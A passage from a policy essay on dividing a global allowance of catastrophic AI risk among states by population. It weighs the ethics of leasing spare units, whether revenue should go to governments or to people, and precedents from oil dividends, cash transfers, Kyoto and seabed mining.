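The comparison exaggerates the harm to the seller. The farmer loses an organ and may become ill, while a state that leases a unit it cannot use loses very little. Suppose a country has 8.2 million people, a thousandth of the world's population. At the end of the phase-in it would have 0.05 units a year, which it could lease for about $400 million if the whole allowance is worth $4 trillion a decade. If it would otherwise have retired them, leasing them would add about four deaths a year on average among its own citizens. At the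 $13 million per life that American regulators use, preventing those deaths would be worth about $53 million, far less than the rent.

A poor state could still get a very bad price. If it sells a unit worth $40 billion to the buyer for only $1 billion, it has been treated unfairly, even if the deal leaves it better off. Forbidding the sale would prevent this but would also deprive the state of the income. Selling through a common agency, or with a minimum price, would be a better remedy.

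A government that needs American loans, weapons or customers may also feel unable to refuse an American offer for its units. A minimum price would not remove this pressure. A treaty could forbid states to tie aid or trade to the purchase of units, but officials could easily do so in private.

### Who has the authority to sell

A thief who sells your watch has no right to pass on ownership of it. *Property Rights and the Resource Curse* (Wenar 2008) applies this principle to oil. A country's natural resources belong to its people, as two widely ratified human rights treaties recognise, so a ruler who sells them without the people's authorisation is selling stolen goods. In practice, other countries let anyone who controls a territory by force sell its resources. Wenar argues that this gives rebels a reason to seize power and dictators the money to keep it.

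Citizens need not approve every contract. For Wenar, their silence can count as consent if they meet three minimal conditions:

- They can find out about the sales.
- They can stop the sales without severe costs to themselves.
- The seller does not subject them to extreme manipulation.

Wenar applies this test using ratings by Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free) on political rights and on civil liberties. A score of 7 on either would disqualify a government from selling resources. By this standard, companies were bringing more than 600 million barrels of stolen oil into the United States each year, 12.7 per cent of its oil imports.

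The same argument applies to units of AI risk, and may even be stronger, because a state's allocation depends only on its population. A dictator who ruled 25 million people would receive about 0.15 units a year, worth around $1.2 billion. Collecting that income would require control of the population but no oil wells or pipelines, so the scheme could give potential coup leaders another reason to seize power.

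Wenar's test would be awkward in a treaty that needs China's signature. China scored 7 for political rights in 2008, so the rule would have barred its government from selling its 3.5 spare units in the example. China would be unlikely to agree to that, especially if the American government used the same ratings in its own policies, as it did when Wenar was writing. A weaker version could require every seller to publish its contracts and let its citizens challenge them in court, but many dictatorships would ignore the second requirement.

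Elected governments have some authority to expose their citizens to danger. They set speed limits, license nuclear power stations and approve airports near cities, and few people think that each decision needs everyone's agreement. A government that leases AI units makes a similar choice on behalf of its own people. But the comparison with oil fails because leasing units also endangers people in other countries. Venezuelans can authorise the sale of Venezuelan oil because they own it, but Indian voters do not own the safety of people in Peru and cannot authorise their government to risk it.

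### People who never agreed

If the small country with 0.05 units leases units that it would otherwise have retired, the world can expect about 4,100 more deaths a year, only about four of them in that country. Its government collects $400 million, and people outside the country, who make up 99.9 per cent of those at risk, receive none of it. A government that is paid to import toxic waste, by contrast, mostly endangers its own people.

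One reply is that the other states accepted the risk when they agreed on a limit of 50 units. This is a good reply if they expected developers to use all 50. But if they accepted the limit because they thought surplus states would leave many units unused, the sale exposes them to more danger than they agreed to. The reply also doesn't cover states outside the treaty, which never agreed to the limit.

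Future people cannot consent either, including the about 1.3 billion children who will be born in the ten years after a treaty is signed. Since no government could get the consent of everyone its decisions put at risk, a more reasonable test, close to Hansson's, is whether future people can expect enough benefit to justify the risk. Better medicine might pass this test, but rent that a government spends on this year's salaries would not.

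A state that uses its units of permitted risk at home also endangers people abroad without their consent. An Indian company that endangers people in Peru has no more permission from them than an American company that buys India's units. The lack of consent therefore counts against selling in particular only if the seller would otherwise have left its units unused.

### Conditions for a legitimate sale

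No single condition would answer all four objections:

| Condition | Some permissions should not be for sale | Poor sellers do not choose freely | Governments lack authority | Others never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | No | No | Yes | No |
| Legislature's approval | No | No | Partly | No |
| Short leases | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| A minimum share that states cannot sell | No | Partly | No | Partly |
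| Liability for the buyer | Partly | No | No | Partly |

A referendum is the clearest way to show that citizens authorise a sale, if they can campaign and vote freely. Holding one for every lease would be impractical, but voters could approve the general terms once a decade. Some countries would need new laws first. India's constitution, for example, makes no provision for a national referendum. The wording could matter a great deal, given how sharply Swiss support fell when the question mentioned money. A poor country's voters may also feel as unable to refuse the income as its government does.

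A legislature could examine the details of a sale more closely. Ghana's constitution requires parliament to ratify contracts for minerals and other natural resources, and a treaty could require the same for sales of AI risk units. Approval means little where the ruling party chooses the legislators, or where legislators see the price but not the buyer's safety record. A treaty should therefore require sellers to publish the price and the safety record before the vote.

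Short leases would let citizens reverse a decision they disliked. If leases ended within a year of each general election, a new government would not have to honour its predecessor's deals for long. Developers would object, since they need several years to recover the cost of a data centre. A short lease can't undo a catastrophe or recall a stolen dangerous model, but it gives future voters a say over later risks and lets a poor state ask for a better price when the lease ends.

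A minimum share has a precedent in climate ethics. According to PTRG (2017), a political theory group at the University of Edinburgh, the philosopher Henry Shue argues that a carbon market should protect the emissions poor people need to live. Nobody needs AI units to live, so a minimum would serve instead to stop a desperate government from leasing its whole share and to preserve the country's option to develop AI itself. If each state had to keep 20 per cent of its share, India would keep 1.8 units, use 0.5 and leave 1.3 idle. The African states would leave another 1.8 idle. World risk would fall to 46.9 units or less, but India would lose about $10 billion a year in rent.

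Making the buyer liable for any harm would weaken the comparison with indulgences, because buying a unit would not excuse the developer from responsibility. Liability would also give careless developers a reason to improve. But at $13 million per life, a catastrophe that killed a million people would cause $13 trillion of harm, about two-fifths of a year's American economic output. No developer could pay that, so the buyer's government would have to guarantee the debt or require insurance for part of it. Nobody would be left to pay after human extinction, so regulators would have to penalize near misses and poor safeguards before a catastrophe happened.

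To protect people outside the selling country, negotiators would need to set a global limit that they would accept even if developers used every unit. Leasing could then never raise the risk above the level that member states had approved. The limit would probably be lower, and sellers would probably earn less, than if everyone expected some units to stay idle.

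## Paying the revenue to people or to governments

A government that leases out its spare units could keep the money or divide it equally among residents. States could also let a global fund sell the units and pay people directly. Suppose that at the end of the phase-in, American developers pay $100 billion a year for the 34 spare units, or about $2.9 billion each. That is well below the $8 billion a unit assumed earlier, but a few buyers might be able to hold the price down. Divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, the $100 billion comes to about $12 a year each, or 3 cents a day.

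The table shows who would get the money under each design, before the cost of making the payments. The figures are rounded.

| | Payment to treasuries ($ billion a year) | Equal payment through each state ($ per person a year) | Payment by a global fund ($ per person a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 25 | 17 | 12 |
| African states | 26 | 18 | 12 |
| China | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Rest of the world | 38 | 12 | 12 |
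| European Union | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 12 |

If treasuries keep the money, India's finance ministry receives $25 billion, and a resident might get a better school, a lower tax bill or nothing. If the treaty requires equal payments, the ministry sends each resident $17. A global fund would pay $12 directly into each person's account.

Indians would get less from the fund because it would share the proceeds with Americans and Europeans, whose countries had no units to spare. The difference would disappear if the fund sold all 50 units, including those that developers would otherwise get from their own state's share. It would then collect $147 billion and pay each person about $18. After Indian developers bought the half unit they need, India would be about $25 billion better off, as before.

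A payment of $12 a year would change few lives. A better benchmark is the $30 a month that Fabre (2023) proposes to pay every adult from the sale of carbon permits, enough to lift the 700 million people who earn less than $2 a day out of extreme poverty. Paying that to everyone would cost almost $3 trillion a year, or about $2.1 trillion if only adults received it. Even at $8 billion a unit, the whole AI allowance would raise only $49 per person a year. If American developers had to raise the $3 trillion and passed the whole cost on to Americans, each American would pay around $8,500 a year, which is hard to imagine unless AI had already made them much richer.

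Paying only adults would also favour countries with older populations. The $100 billion would come to $17 for each adult, which is less than $9 per resident in a country where half the people are children. National shares count children, so a country with many children would receive less money than its share of the allowance had raised.

### Alaska, Kenya and Iran

Since 1982 Alaska has paid an equal yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children, from a state fund built on oil revenue. The payment has ranged from about $1,000 to $3,300 since 2020. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no fall in the share of people with jobs, although the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

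Alaskan voters have defended the dividend. In 1999, 83 per cent rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services. But after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the 2016 payment, and the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend needs legislators' approval each year, like other spending. Alaskans could vote against the politicians responsible, but people in Malawi could not vote out the managers of a global fund.

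The strongest evidence that cash helps poor people comes from rural Kenya. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households. The researchers chose at random which of 653 villages would receive the money, which amounted to more than 15 per cent of the local economy. Recipients spent more and owned more. Households that received nothing also spent more, because their neighbours bought goods and labour from them. Prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent, and each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

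These results are of little use for predicting the effects of paying each person $12 a year. A family of five would get $61 a year and need 16 years to collect what the Kenyan households received at once. At $30 a month for each person, the same family would receive $1,800 a year, so the experiment becomes relevant if the revenue is closer to $3 trillion than to $100 billion. Inflation might also be higher if everyone in a country received money at the same time.

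In 2011 the economist Paul Segal estimated that the number of people living on less than a dollar a day would roughly halve if every developing country shared its income from oil, minerals and other natural resources equally among its citizens. Each country would pay only its own people, so poor people in countries without such resources would gain nothing. Population-based AI shares would go to every country, though their price would be much less certain than the price of oil.

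Iran has tried equal payments on a national scale. In late 2010 the government cut energy subsidies and began paying nearly everyone about $45 a month. It left the amount unchanged, and inflation eventually eroded most of its value. A fixed AI payment could lose value in the same way, whereas one that passed on a set fraction of sales revenue would rise and fall with the price of units.

### What windfalls do to governments

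Some countries with valuable oil or minerals have grown more slowly, or become more corrupt, than similar countries without them. Economists call this the resource curse. One explanation is that a government funded by oil doesn't need its citizens' taxes, so it has less reason to serve them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, fear that governments could likewise stop caring about workers once most of their revenue comes from AI. They exaggerate when they say that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both are fairly rich countries. Norway and Botswana have managed large resource incomes well, so the curse is not inevitable.

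Brazil's federal government gives towns money according to their population, and the payments jump at certain population thresholds. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) compares towns just above a threshold with towns just below it and finds that larger transfers led to more corruption and weaker candidates for mayor. National AI shares would also depend on population, so a government could receive more money without governing any better.

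Jakob, Steckel and colleagues (2015) asked in *Climate finance for developing country mitigation* whether large climate payments could cause a similar curse. They drew on research into oil revenue and foreign aid, both of which can be unpredictable and can encourage politicians to compete for the money instead of serving the public. Large inflows can also push up a country's currency, making its other exports less competitive. They think the result would depend on how donors design the payments and how well the recipients' institutions work.

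The risk would be greatest in small economies. If units sold for $8 billion each, Malawi's share would bring in about $1.1 billion a year, nearly a tenth of its economy, while India's would bring in $68 billion, less than 2 per cent of its economy. If safer algorithms then made units nearly worthless, India could absorb the loss, but Malawi might have to dismiss teachers or borrow heavily.

Saving some of the revenue in a fund would help smooth out the effects of a volatile unit price, since a government can spend a steady fraction of the fund each year whatever happens to its income. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) contrasts Alaska's fund, which pays people directly, with Norway's, which supports public services. Either model could provide this stability. A large fund would also tempt a corrupt ruler, but equal payments would at least make theft easier to notice,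 because citizens expecting $17 would know if it didn't arrive.

### The case for letting governments spend it

One person's $12 cannot pay for a competent AI regulator. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, costs about £66 million (roughly $90 million) a year. A hundred institutes of that size would cost $9 billion a year, a little over $1 per person worldwide. Money would not be the main obstacle to creating them, though they would find it hard to recruit enough experts.

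Protection against engineered diseases also depends on pooled money. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that the world needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding to prepare for pandemics. That funding and the hundred institutes would together use less than a fifth of the $100 billion. Most people would probably gain more from this spending than from another $2 a year, and those who didn't want it would be protected too.

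Governments can also use the money to reduce taxes. In a study of American carbon permits, Parry and Williams found that auctioning the permits and cutting income taxes would cost the economy least, because lower taxes encourage people to work and invest. But this would favour richer people. Paying equal dividends instead would favour poorer people, at a higher total cost. Giving companies free permits would be expensive and unfair to the poor. The case for cutting income taxes is weaker where few people pay them, as in many of the states that would have units to sell.

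At $12 a person, the case for public spending is strong. If annual revenue reached trillions of dollars, regulators and disease surveillance would need only a small part of it, and equal payments would make more sense for the rest. A treaty could therefore reserve the first $20 billion or so for safety and pay most of the remainder to people. The safety spending would need independent auditors, because a corrupt government can steal from that budget as easily as from any other.

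### Surveys on equal global payments

Voters in rich countries like equal global payments much more than their governments' behaviour suggests. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) draws on a 2021–2022 survey of 40,680 people in 20 high- and middle-income countries. Shares in proportion to population were the most popular way to divide a global carbon budget, with majority support in every country and at least 84 per cent support among people who were not indifferent. Grandfathering was the least popular rule everywhere.

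Support for global climate policies was lower when the survey question mentioned the cost to respondents. In high-income countries, 64 per cent of people supported a global carbon budget with tradable national shares. According to Global Government Forum's *Majority of citizens support development of global climate policy, study finds*, only 34 per cent there supported a global carbon tax that would pay everyone a basic income, compared with 61 per cent in middle-income countries. The two policies could move the same money between the same people. But the tax question told people how much their spending would rise, while the question on shares did not say how countries would divide them. People may also think that a quota cuts emissions more reliably than a tax.

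In 2023 Fabre and colleagues asked 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom about a quota called the Global Climate Scheme, which would auction emission permits and pay every adult $30 a month. A typical American would pay $115 a month in higher prices and get $30 back, a loss of $85. In France, according to CNRS News' *Citizens of the world on the same wavelength*, the average loss would be €10. Told what the scheme would cost them, 54 per cent of Americans and 76 per cent of Europeans were in favour. Among Americans, 74 per cent of Biden voters and 26 per cent of Trump voters supported it.

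People sometimes tell pollsters what sounds generous, so the researchers also measured support indirectly. They gave some people a list of policies that included the scheme and others a list without it, and asked only how many policies they supported. The difference between the average answers implied support of 52 per cent in the United States and 72 per cent in Europe, close to the results of asking directly. Somewhat fewer Europeans, 69 per cent, were willing to sign a petition for the scheme. American support was 11 points lower among people who first considered six arguments against the scheme and three in favour. A real campaign by companies with money at stake could reduce support by more.

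*Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) reports a later survey of 12,000 people in eleven countries, including Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Majorities in every country accepted nearly all the global policies tested, even some that would redistribute 5 per cent of the world's income.

None of these questions concerned AI. When people explained their views of the climate scheme in their own words, they mentioned the environment and international cooperation more than poverty, so its popularity may not carry over to payments for permitting AI risk. But the cost might be easier to accept. If Americans paid the whole $100 billion a year for AI units, each would pay about $24 a month, less than a third of what the survey asked them to accept for the climate scheme.

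The answers also support paying people directly. Of those who wanted their country to give more foreign aid only under certain conditions, 73 per cent wanted to be sure the aid would reach people in need and not be diverted. Payments to treasuries would be the hardest design to defend to these voters.

### AI dividends and free compute

Most proposals for an AI dividend would pay people in only one country. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, American permit fees fund a "Citizen's Dividend" that goes only to American adults. The payment starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035, according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*. Americans would need the money because only 8 per cent of them still have jobs by 2036 or 2037 in the scenario, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

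Paying the first year's dividend to about 270 million American adults would cost about $12 trillion. The same money would give everyone in the world almost $1,500 that year, compared with $360 a year under the climate scheme. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project predicts that the average person's real wealth will grow about 200-fold in the 2030s, partly because of the dividend. But the average could rise that much even if most of the gains went to people in a few countries.

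American politicians have also proposed national payments. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes a plan that a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York presented as a response to job losses. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend system instead, objecting that national fixes cannot solve a global problem. An American dividend, for example, would pay nothing to a call-centre worker in Manila who loses a job to an American model.

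In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka compare ways of sharing AI wealth. They think Plan A's permits would work much like a tax on computers and robots that pays for a basic income. Permits should be harder to evade than a tax, because companies would have to buy them before building anything, and officials would closely watch the zones where companies built. But a small group would still own the machines, and everyone else would receive only part of the income.

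The three economists expect computers and robots to earn nearly all income once AI can do every essential job, because software will be plentiful and hardware scarce. They therefore favour either a basic income that grows with the earnings of capital, or universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the capital itself. They add that people should not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, because the policy would then do little to reduce inequality.

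In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed something close to the opposite, a "universal basic compute" in which each person would receive a slice of the computing power behind a future model and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He later suggested dividing part of the world's AI output equally among all 8 billion people. This would give a student in Nairobi something immediately useful, but most people could not use a large amount of computing themselves and would probably sell it. The biggest buyers would be the companies that already had the most.

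A slice of compute also differs from a share of the risk allowance. Someone who uses it to run a finished, well-tested model may create almost no catastrophic risk, while a developer who buys a million slices could train a dangerous new model. Under a risk allowance, the developer would still need enough units to cover that training run. Free compute could therefore exist alongside national shares but not replace them.

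Poor countries could also raise money without selling any permission to create risk. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, which governments would collect where people use AI rather than where companies host it. At a rate of 10 per cent, Kenya's government would collect 10 cents when a customer there bought $1 of AI services. Growiec and colleagues doubt that this revenue would last, because they expect software's share of income to shrink. For the next few years, though, the tax could give surplus states some revenue even if nobody wanted their units. The poorest countries would collect the least from it, as they do from most taxes on consumption.

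Trammell and Ho consider power as well as income. A citizen with a basic income depends on the state to keep paying, while a shareholder has a vote in the company and can collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. At the extreme, they imagine giving each citizen a switch that could shut down some of the machines. National shares give states a little of this power, but a global fund that had to sell every unit would leave people with only a promise of payment.

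### Getting the money to people

A fund that pays everyone must identify each person and make sure nobody collects twice. Roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and about 1.3 billion adults have no bank or mobile-money account. These are often the people who need the money most. Finding them is expensive. If identifying and paying each person cost $2 a year, that would use up a sixth of a $12 annual payment. Paying $120 once a decade would cut the cost, but many people would die, move or lose their phone between payments.

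Good identity systems can reduce theft. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar tested biometric payment cards in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh in an experiment covering areas with about 19 million people. Payments arrived faster, and officials stole less. But the same researchers found that stricter identity checks for subsidised food in another state, Jharkhand, did not reduce theft at first, and that some people who had not registered their identity numbers lost benefits.

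A private system might reach people whose governments have not registered them. World, a project that Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to prove that each is a unique human, and has given them cryptocurrency for signing up. Kenya suspended it in 2023 over privacy concerns, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. A fund that offered poor people money for their biometric data would, like World, face the objection that they were not really free to refuse.

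Some governments would block the payments. North Koreans would be due about $320 million a year, but their government would almost certainly not let foreigners send money to individual citizens. The fund could hold the money until people could collect it, although that might take decades. It could also spend the money on refugees, or let the government distribute it and accept that officials would keep most of it. Fabre's climate scheme would exclude countries that refused to join, which would give governments a reason to take part but punish citizens for their rulers' decision.

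Governments can also offset the payments without blocking them. If people in a poor district start receiving $360 a year from abroad, their government might cut the local health budget by the same amount. Direct payments can also be stolen. GiveDirectly, the charity that delivered the Kenyan transfers, lost about $900,000 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after its own staff helped divert payments.

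Even people who receive their full entitlement may not keep it. In 1992 the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people quickly sold theirs for cash, at prices that valued all of Russian industry at less than $12 billion, and a small group of investors ended up owning much of it. People could also sell a permanent right to AI revenue for far less than it is worth. Someone who can borrow only at 50 per cent interest would gain by selling a right to $12 a year forever for $25, about a tenth of its value at 5 per cent interest.

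The usual protection is to let people spend each payment as they like but forbid them to sell or borrow against future ones. Trammell and Ho note that American law already treats social security this way. The same rule could apply to free compute, so that people could sell this year's share but not those for the next ten years. The ban would sometimes hurt the people it was meant to protect, since a farmer who needs $200 today for a child's operation may care little about $12 a year in 2050.

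## Whether population-based shares would win support for global limits in the Global South

Revenue from AI units could also persuade governments to support a global limit. States without frontier developers would let inspectors into their data centres, refuse to host developers that broke the limit, and help punish states that ignored it. In return, they would get shares to lease. If American developers paid $100 billion a year, as in the previous example, India would collect $25 billion and African states $26 billion. Most of the recipients belong to the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Frontier states would have little reason to agree unless they needed those countries' support and could not get it for less money.

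### What their support is worth

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries such as India and Singapore could do a lot to prevent or cause an AI catastrophe. Developers could train dangerous models in these countries' data centres, and local engineers could modify models that companies release openly. One technique cut the memory needed to adapt a model with 65 billion parameters from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, little enough for a single chip. Inspectors who visited only the largest companies would miss this work. But engineers can modify a powerful model only if somebody releases or steals it, and the American and Chinese governments could forbid releases without other countries' agreement.

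Abungu and colleagues also suggest making dangerous models more expensive by raising the minimum wage for workers who label data and rate models' answers, and by raising taxes on the companies that employ them. One contractor reportedly paid Kenyan workers $13 to $16 a day. Employing 10,000 such workers at ten times that wage would cost a developer about $400 million a year, far less than the $6.6 billion projected for the leading training run of 2028. Abungu and colleagues concede that rich companies might simply pay.

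Its diplomatic argument is stronger. Developing countries controlled neither the energy industry nor the drug industry, but they got the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" into the 1992 climate convention, and in 2001 they won a declaration that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. If they came to believe that highly capable AI was essential to their development, they could use the same diplomatic skills to oppose a limit.

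In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. Those two would be the first members of the agreement's executive council. Other states would join the coalition because they understood the danger, wanted security and access to AI infrastructure, or feared sanctions.

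Even so, Scher and colleagues do not think a deal between the two powers alone would be enough. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their plan also requires monitoring wherever more than 16 H100 chips are kept together. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities can afford, so inspectors would need the cooperation of far more governments than the few that could host a frontier developer.

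Both papers therefore treat other countries' cooperation as necessary, but they disagree about what it would take to secure it. The history of nuclear weapons provides some evidence for each side. The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and almost every state eventually joined. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. Members without nuclear weapons also got a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology, so pressure was not the only inducement to join.

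Cooperation could be very valuable to the United States. Suppose an unlicensed project outside the treaty creates 5 units of risk a year. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that is about 17,000 American deaths a year on average. At $13 million per life, preventing them is worth about $227 billion, more than twice the assumed cost of the spare units.

Population is a poor guide to which states could host an unlicensed AI project. Singapore would receive about $110 million a year, which is trivial for such a rich country. The Democratic Republic of the Congo would receive about $2 billion, although it could not host a frontier developer soon. If frontier states cared only about stopping unlicensed projects, they could pay the two dozen or so countries with suitable data centres and offer the rest nothing.

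Shares might not even stop countries in the Global South from hosting secret projects. Kenya's share would bring in about $1 billion a year. A developer that secretly ran a 5-unit project there would avoid paying almost $15 billion a year for units, so it could offer Kenya $3 billion and still keep most of the savings. The threat of losing its share would not be enough to make the government refuse. The treaty would also need penalties such as cutting off the supply of chips.

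Frontier states could also ask why they should pay for a limit that protects everyone. If a treaty cut the world's risk from 100 units to 50, India could expect about 740,000 fewer deaths a year. That benefit exceeds India's $25 billion in rent if its government values each life at more than $34,000. If the government thought the danger was a hundred times smaller, that threshold would be $3.4 million. Shares would therefore matter most to governments that doubt the danger, or that expect a limit to slow their growth a lot.

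### Access, chips, training, money and votes

Besides shares, frontier states could offer other benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists three kinds: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a portion of the profits. Some people favour such offers as a way to reduce poverty or make countries less dependent on foreign technology. Governments may also use them to win allies. The paper suggests making them conditional on joining a safety agreement, modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers.

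The next table compares these offers with national shares.

| Offer | What the state gains | How a frontier state could take it back | Possible effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| National share | Rent, or the power to withhold units | Ignore the limit or leave the treaty | Rises if the units would otherwise stay idle |
| Access to models | Better services almost immediately | Switch off access | Rises if people misuse the models |
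| Chips and data centres | Capacity to run and adapt models | Stop supplying replacements | Rises if new developers join the race |
| Training | Skilled engineers and inspectors | Cannot, though people may emigrate | Falls with better inspection, rises with new developers |
| Money | Whatever the government chooses | Stop paying | Little direct effect |
| Votes | Influence over the limit | Leave or bypass the institution | Depends on how states vote |

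Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology with a country that is behind could bring it close enough to the leader that it decides the race is worth entering. Sharing money could have the opposite effect, because a country that will receive part of the winner's profits has less to fear from losing. Leasing out units is more like sharing money, as long as the country that receives the rent doesn't spend it on its own frontier project.

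*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines three aims: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. National shares would directly serve only the first, though a government could spend the rent from its share on training people to test models. Christoph's plan to fund auditors from permit auctions would address the need for these skills more directly. It also includes mutual recognition of audits, so a developer that passed an inspection in Kenya, for example, would not need to repeat it elsewhere. This could give developing countries a regular role in enforcing the limit.

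The main attraction of shares is that countries would be entitled to them, whereas donors can end aid whenever they like, as the United States did with many programmes when it closed its aid agency in 2025. Dennis and colleagues worry that frontier states could withdraw promised AI benefits after other countries came to depend on them, or attach conditions such as exclusive use of one company's cloud services. If states owned shares, American developers would have to lease them, reduce the risk they create or break the treaty.

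But shares are worth only what developers must pay for them. At the end of the phase-in, developers want 50 units and the limit is 50. If negotiators set the limit at 60, nobody would want the extra 10 units, and sellers would compete until the price fell close to zero. The same would happen if developers could exceed the limit without punishment. Shares would also become worthless if the treaty failed, whereas a clinic built with aid money could keep treating patients.

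### Russia's price for ratifying Kyoto

Russia could expect to profit from its spare Kyoto permits if the protocol took effect. That required the support of countries that had produced 55 per cent of the rich world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had produced 36 per cent and Russia 17 per cent, which left 47 per cent for the other countries. Russia's support therefore became essential after the United States abandoned the protocol.

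Russia used this position to ask for more. In 2001 other governments agreed to raise the maximum credit for its managed forests from about 18 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. Russia still had not ratified in May 2004, when the European Union agreed on terms for it to join the World Trade Organization. President Vladimir Putin said the agreement would help to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect the following February.

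The spare permits helped bring Russia into the negotiations, but they were probably not decisive, because their main buyer had left and the trade agreement was more valuable and more certain. Russia could ask for that agreement because the rule for bringing the treaty into force gave it bargaining power. An AI treaty could give surplus states similar power. If it needed ratification by states with two-thirds of the world's people, India and the African states could together block it, since they have about 36 per cent.

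### Minerals on the deep seabed

The law of the sea is a less encouraging precedent. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its minerals were the common heritage of mankind. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea created an International Seabed Authority to control mining there and share the benefits. A company that wanted to mine would have to identify two promising areas and leave one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. Companies would also have to make their technology available to the Enterprise, and limits on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

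The Reagan administration refused to sign, and most other industrial countries did not ratify. By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, nearly all from developing countries. But few of its members had the technology to mine the seabed or the money to run the Authority.

Governments therefore rewrote the mining rules in July 1994. They cancelled compulsory technology transfer and the production limits, and ended members' duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine. They also gave groups of states on the Authority's council, including major consumers of the metals, the power to block decisions. Germany, Japan, France and Britain then joined. The United States had still not joined by April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law.

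Developing countries kept the reserved areas and the principle of sharing. The Authority has since considered formulas for dividing mining proceeds that start with each country's population and adjust for its income. These may be the closest existing counterpart to population-based shares of AI risk, but nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially by 2025, so there were no proceeds to divide.

Countries that make frontier AI could similarly refuse to join until other countries accepted smaller shares. Developing countries gave way in 1994 partly because seabed mining looked much less profitable than it had in the 1970s, so they were giving up little. They would have more to lose over AI, but also more to bargain with, because AI companies, unlike seabed miners, want customers in India and Brazil.

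### What governments asked for in 2026

No government appears to have asked for permitted AI risk to be divided among countries in proportion to population, though a delegate could have suggested the idea without attracting attention. Developing countries have mostly asked for a say in the rules, access to AI and help building the capacity to manage it.

Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that at a UN Security Council session in September, the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries should not be "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere or receive standards they had little part in writing. In the same report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres compares AI with climate change and calls for developing countries to have an equal voice on both, which is a claim to equal power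 in decisions rather than to equal shares of a risk allowance.

That month the foreign ministers of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, complained in their *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) that the world's trading, financial and technological systems remain inequitable. They also defended the UN's central role in global governance.

Some governments already support stronger controls without being offered shares. The leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first signatories included the presidents of Kenya and South Africa and the prime minister of Singapore, but not India, Brazil, China or the United States. The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable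 verification and convene states when AI passed certain capability thresholds. By 20 November, 32 states had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

This suggests that frontier states could get some support in exchange for very little. But Kenya gave up little by signing, because the appeal doesn't limit AI development, so its signature is little evidence of what it would do if a limit delayed useful technology.

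India's main concern seems to be access to AI. In February it hosted an AI summit in New Delhi, with a working group on "democratising AI resources" such as computing power. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes India and many other developing countries as focusing on who can use frontier models and on what terms. India argued for equitable entitlements at Kyoto and would gain more from population-based AI shares than any other country, so it could revive the argument if governments seriously discussed a global limit. But it is also subsidising its own AI models, and might prefer more freedom to build them over extra units it could lease out.

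The African Union's 2024 AI strategy focuses on development, skills and infrastructure. In 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. At that year's BRICS summit in Brazil, leaders of large emerging economies, including India and China, called for AI governance that is centred on the UN and meets developing countries' needs.

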